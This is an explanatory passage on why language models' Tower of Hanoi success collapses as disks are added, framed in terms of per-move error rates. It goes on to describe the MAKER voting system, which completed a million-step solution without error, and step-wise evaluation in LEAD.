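| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each disk added to a Tower of Hanoi puzzle roughly doubles the number of moves, so if a model's accuracy per move stays constant, each disk roughly squares its success rate. A graph of success rate against number of disks can therefore show a sudden collapse even when the error rate per move hasn't changed. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks. A constant accuracy of about 99.33% per move would give success rates of 43% at seven disks, 18% at eight and 3% at nine. With about 25 attempts at each size, a model with a 3% success rate would have a more than 40% chance of failing all of them. R1's collapse between eight and nine disks is therefore no evidence that it changed its method there.

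Slips would also explain why putting the method in the prompt made no difference. The models could probably state the method already, and being told it again would not stop them from making mistakes while carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues also found no improvement on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, but this explanation is less secure there because the models may not have known the method.

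Other results do not fit a constant slip rate. If the rate were constant, the first wrong move should come at about the same point in any long puzzle. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically got more than 100 moves into a ten-disk solution and fewer than 50 into a 12-disk one. The shorter chains of thought on large puzzles also suggest that the models approached them differently. And when the researchers removed the randomness from R1's choice of words, it failed on all eight-disk puzzles instead of most of them, so that randomness was not the source of the errors. River Crossing needs another explanation, since even a model that slipped on one move in a hundred would complete 11 moves about 90% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web.

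The collapse is thus good evidence that these models, in 2025, could not reliably carry out the general algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in one long answer, but poor evidence about whether they had learned it. The scores are not evidence about the models of late 2026. The puzzle is now famous as a test, and outside testers cannot know how many worked solutions have entered those models' training data.

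### A million moves without an error

If slips are the main obstacle, correcting them at every move should remove it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, MAKER, that did this for the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER asks a model for one move at a time and includes only the information needed for that move, so earlier text cannot confuse the model. The model returns the move and the resulting position, and an ordinary program passes these on to the next request.

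MAKER asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other answer. It discards answers with formatting errors, because those are more likely to be wrong in other ways too. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the vote picks the right one with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The table applies this formula to a model that gets 99% of single moves right.

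| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

One additional vote makes errors about a hundred times rarer, so a modest number of repeated requests can offset the greater chance of error in a very long task. MAKER completed all the moves without an error in 2025. Meyerson and colleagues report that relatively small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

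The formula assumes that errors in repeated answers are independent. If a model consistently gave the same wrong move in some position, that move would win every vote. Averaging several Neural GPUs had the same weakness. A million correct moves are strong evidence that such positions did not occur in this puzzle.

The result shows only that a language model can supply a step that works at any point in a very long computation, because the surrounding program keeps the computation going. That program gives the model a fresh start at every move, like the resets in the recursive Neural Programmer-Interpreter. The researchers also decided in advance what counted as a single step, which is easy for the Tower of Hanoi and much harder for most practical work.

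Examining each step separately also makes errors easier to identify. *LEAD* (2026) compares models that solve the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in one long text with models that receive only the current position and return one move. Both must write each move and the resulting position, so a tester can tell whether a model chose the wrong move or chose the right move but recorded the new position incorrectly. A score for the whole puzzle does not distinguish between these errors.
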